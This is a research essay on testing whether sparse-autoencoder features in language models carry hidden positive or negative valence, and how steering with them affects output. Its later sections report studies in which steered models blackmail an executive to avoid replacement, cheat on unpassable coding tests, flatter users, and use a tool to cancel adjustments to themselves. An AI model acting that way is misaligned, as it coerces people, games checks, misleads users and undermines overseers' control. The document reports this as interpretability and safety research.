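In a space with n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine of 0.10 is therefore about six standard deviations from zero, which two random directions would almost never reach. But because 0.10² is 0.01, only 1% of the feature direction's squared length lies along the valence direction. Neither figure measures how much valence the feature adds in practice.

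That also depends on how strongly the feature is active. If both vectors have length 1, the shift along valence is

shift = f × cos(d, v)

where f is the feature's strength. Suppose that positive and negative passages typically lie 20 units apart along v. A feature with a cosine of −0.10 and a strength of 50 moves the residual stream by 5 units towards the negative side, a quarter of that gap. At a strength of 2, it moves the residual stream by 0.2 units, which is probably negligible.

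The test uses the decoder vector because the test concerns what the feature adds. Each feature also has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports angles of 24 to 50 degrees between the two vectors. A researcher could also compare the encoder vector with the valence direction. If their dot product is negative, moving the residual stream towards the negative side makes the feature more likely to be active, which would be a sign of input-side loading.

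### Why random vectors are a poor yardstick

The 0.017 figure assumes that decoder vectors are spread evenly in all directions, but they are not. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes how a few "rogue dimensions" produce unusually large activations in the residual stream. The SAE and the valence direction both come from such activations, so a decoder vector could align with the valence direction only because both are large in the same few dimensions.

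*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares features from two SAEs of different sizes for GPT-2, which gives an idea of how uneven the spread is. Even a feature from the larger SAE with no close match in the smaller one had nearest neighbours there with cosines of around 0.3. The nearest of 768 random vectors in that model's 768 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.11.

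The SAE's other decoder vectors are a better baseline. The researcher computes the cosine with valence for all 16,384 features and compares the feature in question with the rest. Suppose these cosines average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A feature at 0.10 is then two standard deviations above the average, and if the distribution is roughly normal, about 370 features score at least as high. The feature would be a candidate for further tests, but its score would no longer count as a one-in-a-billion result.

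If many of the SAE's features are evaluative, they widen the distribution used in this comparison, and a feature with a real loading may look ordinary. The comparison can therefore rank features but can't establish how many are loaded. A researcher could get a second baseline by shuffling the labels "positive" and "negative" among the original passages, rebuilding v from each shuffle, and computing the feature's cosine with each resulting direction. These directions come from the same activations as v, so they share any rogue dimensions, but they have no systematic connection with valence.

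### Separating topic from attitude

A feature for cancer would probably have a negative cosine, because cancer is unpleasant whatever the writer's attitude. Ideally, a researcher would split the decoder vector into a topic part and an evaluative part, then test only the evaluative part.

Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, tried something similar with word vectors. They wanted to separate a phrase's denotation, what it refers to, from its connotation, the attitude it conveys. For example, "estate tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, but its American opponents prefer "death tax". The researchers trained one network to keep information about a speech's topic while removing information about the speaker's party, and another to do the reverse. If this worked, "estate tax" and "death tax" would move closer together in the denotation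 space and further apart in the connotation space.

The tax's two names moved as expected in a version trained on speeches in Congress with topic labels. The cosine between them started at 0.89, rose by 0.08 in the denotation space and fell by 0.84 in the connotation space. In the same version, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens" moved the wrong way in both spaces. A version trained on partisan news did better, with 10 of 11 pairs moving the right way in each space. But when Webson and colleagues used that version's denotation vectors in a search engine, the share of relevant documents among the top ten fell from 0.78 to 0.37, so the separation had also removed much of the topic information.

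They measured connotation by which party or side used a phrase, which isn't the same as measuring praise or blame. A better measure wouldn't solve the harder problem of separating topic from evaluation. To remove the topic from a decoder vector, a researcher could build a direction for cancer from passages about cancer and subtract it. If those passages are mostly grim, the direction also contains negativity, and subtracting it removes some of the evaluation along with the topic.

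Controlling for topic by comparison is probably safer. The emotion vectors, for example, came from stories on the same topics for every emotion. For an SAE, a researcher could compare the cosine of one cancer feature with those of other cancer features. If most are around −0.08 and one is at −0.25, that one deserves a closer look.

### Different layers and different poles

The valence direction should come from the same layer as the SAE. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) reports emotion vectors from nearly every layer of two open models. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation between the vectors' main axis and human valence ratings peaked at 0.83 in layer 16 of 42 and fell sharply in later layers. In Apertus-8B, it was near zero for the first half of the network and reached 0.76 near the end. The axis also changed direction between layers. In one condition, the absolute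 cosine between valence directions from any two Apertus layers never exceeded 0.49, so a direction from the wrong layer could easily miss a feature's real valence loading.

Changing the stories changed the axis, even when the overall arrangement of the emotions stayed similar. Some of this instability may come from using only nine stories per emotion, whereas Anthropic used 1,200. A feature's cosine with the axis is more convincing if it stays similar across two independent sets of stories.

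Positive and negative content might even peak in different layers. *Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) tested three small models on sets of three sentences about the same event, in which someone "got accepted into" a PhD programme, "got rejected from" it, or just received an email about it. The predicted next words were usually more positive after the good news than after the neutral sentence, and more negative after the bad news. Both shifts occurred in 69% to 85% of the sets, which is good evidence that the models responded to more than the topic.

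To locate the effect, Venkatesh ran each model on the neutral sentence and replaced the residual stream at one layer with that from the good or bad version. The most effective layer was 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news. This contrast may be less clear than it looks, because the score counted words such as "congratulations" as positive, but its negative words included "noted", "fine" and "okay", which are closer to neutral. The early peak for bad news could therefore partly reflect a loss of enthusiasm.

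Still, one direction may not serve both ends of the scale equally well at a given layer. A researcher can build two by subtracting a neutral average:

p = (mean on positive passages) − (mean on neutral passages)

n = (mean on negative passages) − (mean on neutral passages)

The original direction v is p − n. Using p and n separately also helps with features for strong feelings of any kind. Such a feature could line up with both p and n, and the two would cancel out in its cosine with v, much as praise and blame cancel out in an average over passages. Tigges and colleagues found a direction that separates emotionally charged words, both positive and negative, from neutral ones.

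### Alignment without effect

A cosine is calculated from two sets of numbers without running the model. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high cosine between two features therefore shows that they write in similar directions, but not that one changes the other or even that they are active on the same tokens. The same limitation applies to a feature and valence, because later layers might ignore the valence that the feature adds, or another component might offset it.

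Even a direction that predicts sentiment well may have little influence on the output. In Radwan's experiments, the nine-emotion axis separated positive from negative text in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models. Adding it to the residual stream shifted the tone of the output in the Llama and Mistral models, but had no detectable effect in Qwen and Gemma. Radwan's axis had no neutral-text correction, which might be one reason. Khan and colleagues shifted the sentiment answers of two other Qwen models. Their raw valence direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, but the corrected direction had more effect than any of them.

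Ablation is stronger evidence than cosine similarity, but it needs careful controls. Radwan found that removing the axis lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5.5 to 37.2 points in three models, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points. Radwan measured accuracy with a separate classifier applied to the model's activations, so the drop shows that the information was gone from the activations. It does not show that the model had been using that information for its own answers.

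Khan and colleagues identified a further difficulty, which is that random directions can make up less of the activations than the directions being tested. When they removed all their emotion directions from the smaller Qwen model, its accuracy on tweets fell by 9.3 points, compared with 0.8 points for an equal number of random directions. But the emotion directions made up 4.7% of the squared length of the activations and the random ones only 0.8%. When they matched the amounts removed, accuracy fell only 2.4 points more for the emotion directions than for the random ones. On film reviews the difference was 0.7 points, and no effect there was significant after correction for multiple tests. Tigges and colleagues and Radwan did not match the amounts in this way, so their controls may exaggerate the contrast.

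A cosine near zero doesn't rule out an effect either. Two features can each have a low cosine with a third and still activate it together. Similarly, a feature for every use of "cause" could have a cosine of zero in its own layer but an output-side loading that arises only in later layers.

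## Testing what the feature does to the output

The text that activates a feature and the feature's alignment with a valence direction are indirect evidence of what it makes the model write. Changing the feature's strength and comparing the outputs gives direct evidence. Several groups have done this to check whether labels describe a feature's effects. They measured topics, individual tokens or style rather than valence, so the test for output-side loading proposed below combines their methods in a way nobody has yet validated.

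### Why the effect can differ from the activating text

A language model predicts the next token, so a feature that detects one topic may be useful for predicting words about another that usually follows it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words related to war. This makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But an explainer that saw only the activating text would write a label about business, and someone who amplified the feature because of that label would get text about war.

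War is much more unpleasant than competition, so the feature probably also makes the output more negative, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not measure this.

### Estimating the effect from the decoder vector

The cheapest way to estimate what a feature promotes is vocabulary projection:

w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

Here d is the decoder vector, and LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies just before its last step. W_U is the unembedding matrix, which converts the residual stream into a number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that adding a decoder vector raises the logits of the tokens whose columns in W_U align with it.

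Adding to a word's logit multiplies its probability relative to other words. Suppose a model assigns "damage" and "delight" equal probability as the next word, and a feature adds 1 to the logit of "damage" and subtracts 1 from that of "delight". "Damage" then becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "delight".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest, and had GPT-4o mini write a label from them. A researcher looking for evaluation could also compare the two ends of the list:

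V_proj = (mean valence of the most promoted tokens) − (mean valence of the most suppressed tokens)

This would be a rough screen at best, because many tokens are word fragments or pieces of code that have no valence rating.

Projection also skips every layer between the feature and the output. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that in early layers the projected tokens often resemble the tokens that activate the feature, so the projection may only repeat information already in the activating text. In late layers, the projection comes closer to the feature's real effect.

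A second method includes the later layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, then ran it again with the feature fixed at a high value. They averaged the change in each token's logit and gave the explainer the tokens whose logits rose or fell the most.

As applied, neither method distinguished between concepts that a feature promotes and concepts that it suppresses. This simplification is tolerable for a topic label but a serious problem for evaluative meaning. A feature that promotes words of praise and one that suppresses them could get the same label, despite having opposite effects on the output.

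### Two tests of a label

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared these labels with ordinary ones from activating text, using one test for each end of the feature.

In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group activates the feature more strongly on average.

In the output test, the model under study continues three short openings, such as "I think" and "We", at four strengths of the feature. It does the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, reads the label and the three sets of texts, then picks the set that fits it. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

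The tests covered 12,160 features: 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, plus 2,560 single neurons from the chat version of Llama. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed for two of these groups. The Llama features come from inside the layers, and the GPT-2 features come from the residual stream.

| Source of the label | Llama, input test | Llama, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
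|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56.4 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Vocabulary projection | 20.2 | 48.2 | 23.7 | 42.8 |
| Changed logits | 25.4 | 53.1 | 25.4 | 43.4 |
| One label from all three kinds of data | 62.7 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 47.2 |
| The three labels joined together | 39.1 | 55.5 | 42.4 | 46.9 |

The margins of error are two to three points, so the single-source labels did about equally well on the output test in these groups. The difference was clearer for residual-stream features in Gemma-2, where labels from activating text passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for projection and 54.9% for changed logits. Combining sources raised Gemma-2's scores on both tests by 6 to 10 points over the best single source.

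These percentages look better than they are, because the judge is right a third of the time by luck. If it recognises the effect of a share k of the features and guesses on the rest, then

pass rate = k + (1 − k)/3

On this simple model, a pass rate of 49.2% gives a k of about 24%, and 56.5% gives about 35%. The lower figure means that a label from activating text matches the feature's effect for only about one Gemma-2 feature in four. Some mismatches may not be due to the label, because some features may have no describable effect at these strengths.

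Neither test checks whether a label mentions evaluation. In the input test, the prompt calls for inactive sentences unrelated to the label, so the invented feature could be labelled "the verb cause" and still pass. In the output test, the judge can usually recognise the right texts by their topic. The judge also reads texts produced at positive and negative strengths together, so a label could pass without anyone knowing which way the feature pushes the output.

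The generated texts can contain plenty of evaluation. One published set comes from a feature described as "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions". The model described flies in a restaurant as an epidemic and worms in a barn as a crisis when the feature was amplified, and wrote bland remarks about films and software when it was suppressed. Someone reading the label would expect news about disease, but might not expect the feature to make everyday nuisances sound like emergencies.

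### How often the two ends match

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared two labels by hand for each of 100 Gemma-2 features, one from activating text and one from projection. The labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the projection label gave a broader version of the same concept. For another 23%, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. For the remaining 13%, the labels had no clear relation.

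Liu and colleagues found even less agreement. Their system writes separate labels for what activates a feature and what it promotes, then revises each label against its own test. Of 250 features in Gemma-2-2B, 215 had two labels that passed. The two labels expressed the same concept for only 29.3% of these features. For 63.7%, the concepts were different but related, such as tourism on the input side and the names of destinations on the output side. For the remaining 7%, the concepts had no apparent connection, as with a feature that was active on "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst". These shares are approximate, since two researchers who independently sorted 40 of the features agreed on only 70% of them.

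A feature studied by Liu and colleagues is probably the published case that comes closest to having an evaluative effect on the output that its label leaves out. Neuronpedia labels it "Isolation and individualism", but they found that it is active on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting", "cruel" and "terrible". A reader of the label might expect some sadness but is unlikely to expect disgust. The evidence is limited because they chose the feature as an illustration and measured only changes in the next token, so it is unclear whether whole passages would become more negative.

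Their scoring method can reward a label for mentioning evaluation, which the usual scores barely do:

S_out = coverage − penalty

Coverage is the share of the total logit increase that falls on tokens matching the label. The penalty is the logit decrease on suppressed tokens that match the label, divided by the total logit increase. Suppose a feature raises the logits of "horrible" and "cruel" by 10 in total and lowers those of "wonderful" and "kind" by 6. The label "emotional adjectives" matches all four words, so it scores 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.5. The label "harshly negative adjectives" matches only the raised words and scores 1. The narrower label loses this advantage if the suppressed tokens have nothing to do with evaluation.

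Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the mismatch without labels. They took the 20 tokens at the top of a feature's vocabulary projection and calculated two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the listed tokens more likely after the neutral opening "In my experience,":

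S_out = P(with amplification) − P(without), where P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here p and r are the probability and rank of the highest-ranked token on the list, and |V| is the vocabulary size.

Few of the 2,600 features scored in Gemma-2 2B and the 4,200 in Gemma-2 9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero, and those in between had low scores on both. One early feature was active on "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it did nothing until the model broke down and repeated "school". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

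Among features with high input scores, the words the model generated were often collocates of the top token on the list, as "school" is of "primary". Amplifying a feature for "contact" produced "lenses", and amplifying one for "long" produced "term". Arad and colleagues had collocation data for only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, and they were not studying evaluative meaning. Still, the pattern makes it more plausible that amplifying a feature for every use of "cause" would make a model write about harm.

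A low output score doesn't rule out an evaluative loading, because the score depends on a single token. If unfavourable words together have a 4% chance of coming next, and a feature raises the logit of each by 0.5, their combined chance rises to about 6.4%. That could make a long text noticeably more negative, but if the 4% is spread over hundreds of words, no single word gains enough to affect the score.

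### A label that fits at one strength

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one typical strength, which is not enough. They varied the strength and compared single features with groups of features and with random directions. They measured register (a text's voice and vocabulary) and not valence, but their results still bear on how to test for evaluative meaning.

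One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had the label "AI self-disclaimer" because its activating examples were mostly answers in which the model denied having thoughts or emotions. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 answers at each strength.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

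Amplifying the feature reduced the disclaimers, which should not have happened if the label described the feature's effect. At +500, the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, with phrases such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". Most answers at this strength were also degraded, with only 12 of 96 passing a check for repetition and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

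A similar feature in Gemma-2-2B gave a cleaner result. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of these answers passed the check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but Qwen's text degraded at the strengths that changed its voice. It is therefore unknown how common such switches are.

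A feature's evaluative effect might switch in the same way. The feature could make a model mildly critical at one strength and gushing at another, so a test at a single strength would find only one of these effects.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Steering can also damage the text, and the type of damage depends on the direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features whose labels were about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing one of them at a strength of −500 left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, the model sometimes kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". A strict detector found codes like these in 7 of 72 texts (9.7%).

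The three vectors combined are longer than one alone, so length alone might have caused the damage. To test this, the researchers steered with 50 random directions that distorted the residual stream by about the same amount, and found the codes in only 6 of 2,400 texts. They also tried five other sets of three features with the same combined length, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. None of the 360 resulting texts contained the codes.

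However, between 8% and 54% of the texts produced with these unrelated features broke down in other ways, usually a higher share than with the random directions. In Llama, a single feature broke 12.5% of texts on everyday tasks, while random directions of matching strength broke none of 120. Random directions are too mild to serve as the only control, because a feature might lower a text's valence more than a random direction does simply by damaging the text more.

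The usual checks for damage are also unreliable. A common detector flags texts that are very short, repeat one word at least six times in a row or contain a long run of one character. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together at +500, it flagged nothing, although the variety of words had fallen to 35% of normal and every text failed the stricter check. Another common check measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can pass while a fluent text in a new voice fails.

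Repetition could make valence ratings badly misleading. A text that keeps repeating "a terrible and cruel thing" would be rated very negative, even if the repetition had more to do with damage than with anything the feature represents.

### A test for output-side loading

The prompts should allow a favorable or an unfavorable continuation equally well. "I think", "We" and "In my experience," are suitable, and a researcher could add openings that name the feature's topic without judging it, such as "The airline announced". A feature's effect may depend on the context, and *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) treats its consistency across contexts as something to measure. Twenty prompts would be a reasonable minimum. Texts from the same prompt resemble each other, so the researcher should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole prompts. When Riegler and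 Torpmann-Hagen did this for their 87.5% disclaimer rate, the 95% interval widened from 79–93% to 77–97%.

Testing a feature requires at least two steering strengths in each direction, plus unsteered text for comparison. Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose strengths by how far each one shifted the model's next-token predictions, which makes features comparable even if their vectors have different effects. When they doubled the permitted shift, one feature about purchasing made the model repeat the word "purchase" over and over.

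Negative strengths need some care, because an SAE feature's activation never falls below zero. Subtracting the vector where the feature is inactive puts the model in a state that the feature never produces by itself. It also helps to set the feature to zero on passages where it is active and compare the continuations with and without this change.

The controls should include random directions of the same length and unrelated features from the same SAE. The researcher should adjust the strength of each unrelated feature until it shifts the model's predictions as much as the feature under test does.

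As in the corpus test, a language model can rate the valence of the texts on the nine-point scale, with people checking a sample. The raters should see the texts in random order, without the label, feature or strength. Rating texts one at a time is better than asking which set is more negative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suspect that people have trouble detecting subtle changes across many texts, and their language-model judge did better than their human annotators.

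The researcher should compare the variety of words in steered and unsteered text, count the steered texts that repeat a five-word sequence, and report the share that pass these checks. Averaging only the undamaged texts isn't enough, because they may be the ones that the feature affected least.

### Telling a loading from damage

The table contains invented results for two features and two sets of controls. Each cell gives the average valence, with the share of intact texts in brackets.

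| Direction | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 5.9 (80%) | 5.7 (91%) | 5.4 (95%) | 4.8 (90%) | 4.2 (78%) |
| Feature B | 4.5 (38%) | 5.2 (81%) | 5.4 (95%) | 5.2 (79%) | 4.4 (35%) |
| Unrelated features | 5.1 (70%) | 5.3 (88%) | 5.4 (95%) | 5.3 (87%) | 5.0 (69%) |
| Random directions | 5.2 (85%) | 5.4 (93%) | 5.4 (95%) | 5.4 (94%) | 5.2 (86%) |

A researcher who tested only +2 would miss the difference between A and B, because both lower the valence by about a point at that strength. Suppressing A with a negative strength makes the text more positive, as expected if the feature adds negativity, while suppressing B makes it more negative, just as amplifying it does.

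To put a number on this, let V(s) be the average valence at strength s and split the change into two parts:

signed part = [V(+s) − V(−s)] / 2

shared part = [V(+s) + V(−s)] / 2 − V(0)

The signed part of the effect changes sign when the strength does, and it is the estimate of the loading. The shared part is the same in both directions, which is typical of damage to the text. At a strength of 2, feature A has a signed part of −0.85 and a shared part of −0.35, the same shared part as the unrelated features. Feature B has a signed part of −0.05 and a shared part of −0.95, so nearly all of its effect is shared, and most of its texts are also broken.

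Some of the unrelated features will have loadings of their own, so the researcher should compare A with the whole distribution of these features and not only their average. At a strength of 1, A's signed part is −0.45. If the signed parts of 50 unrelated features average zero with a standard deviation of 0.15, A is three standard deviations below the mean, which makes it a good candidate for a repeat test with new prompts.

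A loading can also be one-sided. If amplifying a feature lowers the valence by 1 and suppressing it changes nothing, the signed and shared parts are both −0.5. This is quite likely for neutral prompts, where the feature is inactive, so there is nothing to suppress. A shared part is therefore a reason to check how many texts are intact, but it does not show damage by itself.

One more comparison is necessary to rule out the topic, since a feature for cancer would give results much like A's. If A's label is "airlines", the researcher can have the unsteered model write about airlines and calculate

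L_out = (mean valence of steered texts about the topic) − (mean valence of unsteered texts about the topic)

If the steered texts about airlines average 4.6 and the unsteered ones average 5.3, L_out is −0.7, and the feature adds negativity beyond what is normal for the topic. If both average 4.6, the feature only makes the model talk about airlines, and the label leaves out no evaluative meaning.

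### A label in two parts

What activates a feature often differs from what it promotes, so a label should state both and give the evaluation for each. The first two features in this table are real and the other two are imaginary.

| Feature | Active on | Promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Business and war | competition in business and finance (evaluation not tested) | words of war (unpleasant topic, attitude not tested) |
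| "Isolation and individualism" | the word "alone" (evaluation not tested) | "horrible", "cruel" and similar words (strongly negative) |
| "The verb cause" | "cause" with a bad outcome (negative) | talk of damage and disease (negative) |
| Relief | relief from pain or debt (negative surroundings) | comforting text (positive) |

Adding "not tested" to the label of an untested feature is useful, because a reader who sees only "competition in business" will probably assume that the feature is neutral.

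Whether a feature activates on evaluative words may depend on an earlier word. Liu and colleagues tested nearly all of the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary on one feature and found that none activated it at the start of a text. After the word "Despite", 39 did, and the listed examples include "flawless", "soundness" and "reassurance". The input part of an accurate label might be "favourable words after 'Despite'", although a few examples can't establish that the feature ignores unfavourable words.

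Each part of the label also needs its own test. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined three labels into one for the Llama features, the combined label did best on the output test but much worse on the input test than the label based only on activating text. This is probably because the model writing the test sentences also wrote some about the feature's effects, and those sentences did not activate the feature. For the business and war feature, the test sentences for the first part should be about competition, and a judge of steered text should look for war.

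## What an unnoticed loading does when a feature is used for steering

A user who chooses a feature by its label and amplifies it adds the whole decoder vector to the residual stream, including any evaluative part that the label leaves out. There is little direct research on how that part affects a steered model. But researchers have deliberately steered models with emotion and valence, and measured how often steering towards one behaviour changes others, which gives some idea of what to expect.

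### Why the loading grows with the strength

A decoder vector d consists of a part along the valence direction v and a remainder r that is perpendicular to v. If d and v both have length 1, steering with strength α adds

αd = α cos(d, v) v + αr

The first part is the shift along valence calculated earlier, with the steering strength in place of the feature's own strength. Both parts grow in proportion to the steering strength, so no setting adds the remainder without the valence shift. Someone who raises the strength until the labelled topic appears in the text increases the valence shift by the same factor, and may not think to look for it.

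Steering also applies the loading where the feature would normally be inactive. A feature for airline complaints is active on a few tokens in a few texts, but steering with it usually adds its vector at every token, including those in greetings, tables and questions about something else.

### An early test of features chosen by label

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) remains one of the clearer demonstrations that a label can mislead someone who relies on it for steering, though it is now mainly of historical interest because it used Claude 3 Sonnet and only 29 of that model's millions of features. The researchers varied the strength of features related to social bias and politics and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Its general knowledge held up reasonably well at steering factors between −5 and 5, and fell sharply outside that range.

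Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%, though a user might expect such a feature to reduce bias. The researchers noted that their automated labels captured the topics of the texts where a feature was active, and did not necessarily indicate which way it would push the output.

In another test, a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration itself changed it by only 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, so someone reading its activating examples would not have expected this effect. Some features did have the effects their labels suggested. Amplifying "Neutrality and Impartiality" or "Multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories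 tested.

These tests measured stereotypes and political positions, which are related to praise and blame but not the same thing. Anthropic also estimated each answer from only ten samples, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### What added emotion changes

Sofroniew and colleagues provide more recent evidence, using emotion vectors they built from stories. They first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and turned the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

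They then split the activities into two halves and added an emotion vector only at the tokens that described activities in one half, at a strength of 0.5 (half the average length of the residual stream vector). Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that previously won half its comparisons with another would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the size of the effect correlated strongly with how well each emotion's activity had predicted preferences without steering (r = 0.85).

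Much weaker steering changed how the model behaved. In one test, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" at the same strength lowered it to zero.

The result was similar on programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As the steering strength of "desperate" rose from −0.1 to 0.1, the model's cheating rate rose from about 5% to about 70%.

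The effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is probably more relevant to everyday use. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. One test message came from someone who believed their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely explained why coincidences can look like predictions. With "loving" added at 0.1, it called the supposed ability "a profound gift".

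Steering with a feature that has a harmless label such as "gratitude" could make a model less willing to correct its users if the feature's decoder vector also points towards "loving". This is an inference, since Sofroniew and colleagues steered with vectors built to represent emotions, not with SAE features.

A feature's valence alone would not be enough to predict such effects. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Adding "angry" increased it up to a strength of about 0.025, but at higher strengths the anger disrupted the model's planning, and the model exposed the affair to the whole company. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) compared valence with arousal, the intensity of an emotion. Changing arousal steadily raised or lowered the rate at which models refused requests, while changing valence had a less consistent effect. It therefore makes sense to compare a feature's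 decoder vector with several emotion vectors as well as with a valence direction.

A user who rates only the tone of the output can also miss a change in behaviour. When steering with "desperate" made the model cheat on a programming task, the text contained no clear signs of desperation.

### Valence that leaves no trace in the text

An experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separates the effect of the words from the effect of the model's internal state. As a transformer reads a text, it stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. The same text can therefore produce a different cache if someone steers the model while it reads.

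In the first version, the model visited two zones with meaningless names such as "K7" and "M2", six times each, and wrote a few sentences about each visit. Berg and Kaiser added a valence vector during the visits to one zone but not the other. Then they switched the steering off and asked the model where it would like to continue. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model preferred the steered zone. Part of this effect came from the model's own descriptions, which positive steering had made more positive.

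The second version removed that explanation. The model wrote all its descriptions without steering, and Berg and Kaiser then had it reread the same text while they steered only at the passages about one zone. They measured the preference as

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

and subtracted the value of m from a reading without steering. Every word was identical and the steering was off at the moment of choice, so any difference had to come from the cache. The preference still rose and fell with the valence of the steering.

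The effect was robust in five of seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B) but failed in Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. When Berg and Kaiser also asked which zone the model would rather avoid and combined the answers, in all seven models valence had a larger effect than any of 24 random directions of the same length. But in Qwen3-32B this came entirely from the question about avoiding, and in Gemma-3-27B the effect shrank at the highest strengths.

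Random directions are a weak control because they have little meaning in the model. Berg and Kaiser therefore built three more directions from ordinary contrasts, namely indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. In the five models with a robust effect, these directions shifted choices less than the valence direction did. This is good evidence that the effect comes from valence rather than from steering in general.

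The preference seems to be about the zone itself. In three models, steering had almost the same effect (ratios of 0.99 to 1.08) when the passages described visits by a person called Maya. The model also predicted that someone who had never been to either zone would share the preference.

Suppose someone amplifies a feature with a hidden negative loading while a model summarises a report on one supplier, then stops amplifying it and asks the model to choose between two suppliers. The summary could look neutral and the choice could still be biased. The effect would probably be much smaller than in Berg and Kaiser's experiment. They used a pure valence vector, at strengths up to the highest that kept the text coherent, whereas valence might make up only a small part of a feature's vector.

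A steered model might also undo the steering if it can. In one test, OLMo-2-32B had a tool that cleared an unexplained "adjustment" to its next response. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. Berg and Kaiser leave open whether any experience accompanies these states.

### Estimating the size of a side effect

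The figures for emotion steering allow a rough estimate for a feature. If a decoder vector has a cosine c with an emotion vector, steering at strength s adds about s × c of that emotion. Assuming that effects are linear, a feature's effect through "hostile" would be

change in Elo ≈ −303 × (s × c) / 0.5

With a strength of 1.0 and a cosine of 0.1, the dose is 0.1, a fifth of the 0.5 that Sofroniew and colleagues tested. The estimated drop is about 61 points, which would lower a 50% chance of being chosen to about 41%. Nobody has tested this estimate. A strength of 1.0 is also high, because it adds a vector as long as a typical residual stream vector. At a strength of 0.2, the estimated drop is 12 points.

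The steering setup also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues steered several middle layers at once, while an SAE user usually steers one. They also steered only some of the activities, whereas adding a vector throughout the conversation would affect both options in a comparison, so the effects on preference might largely cancel.

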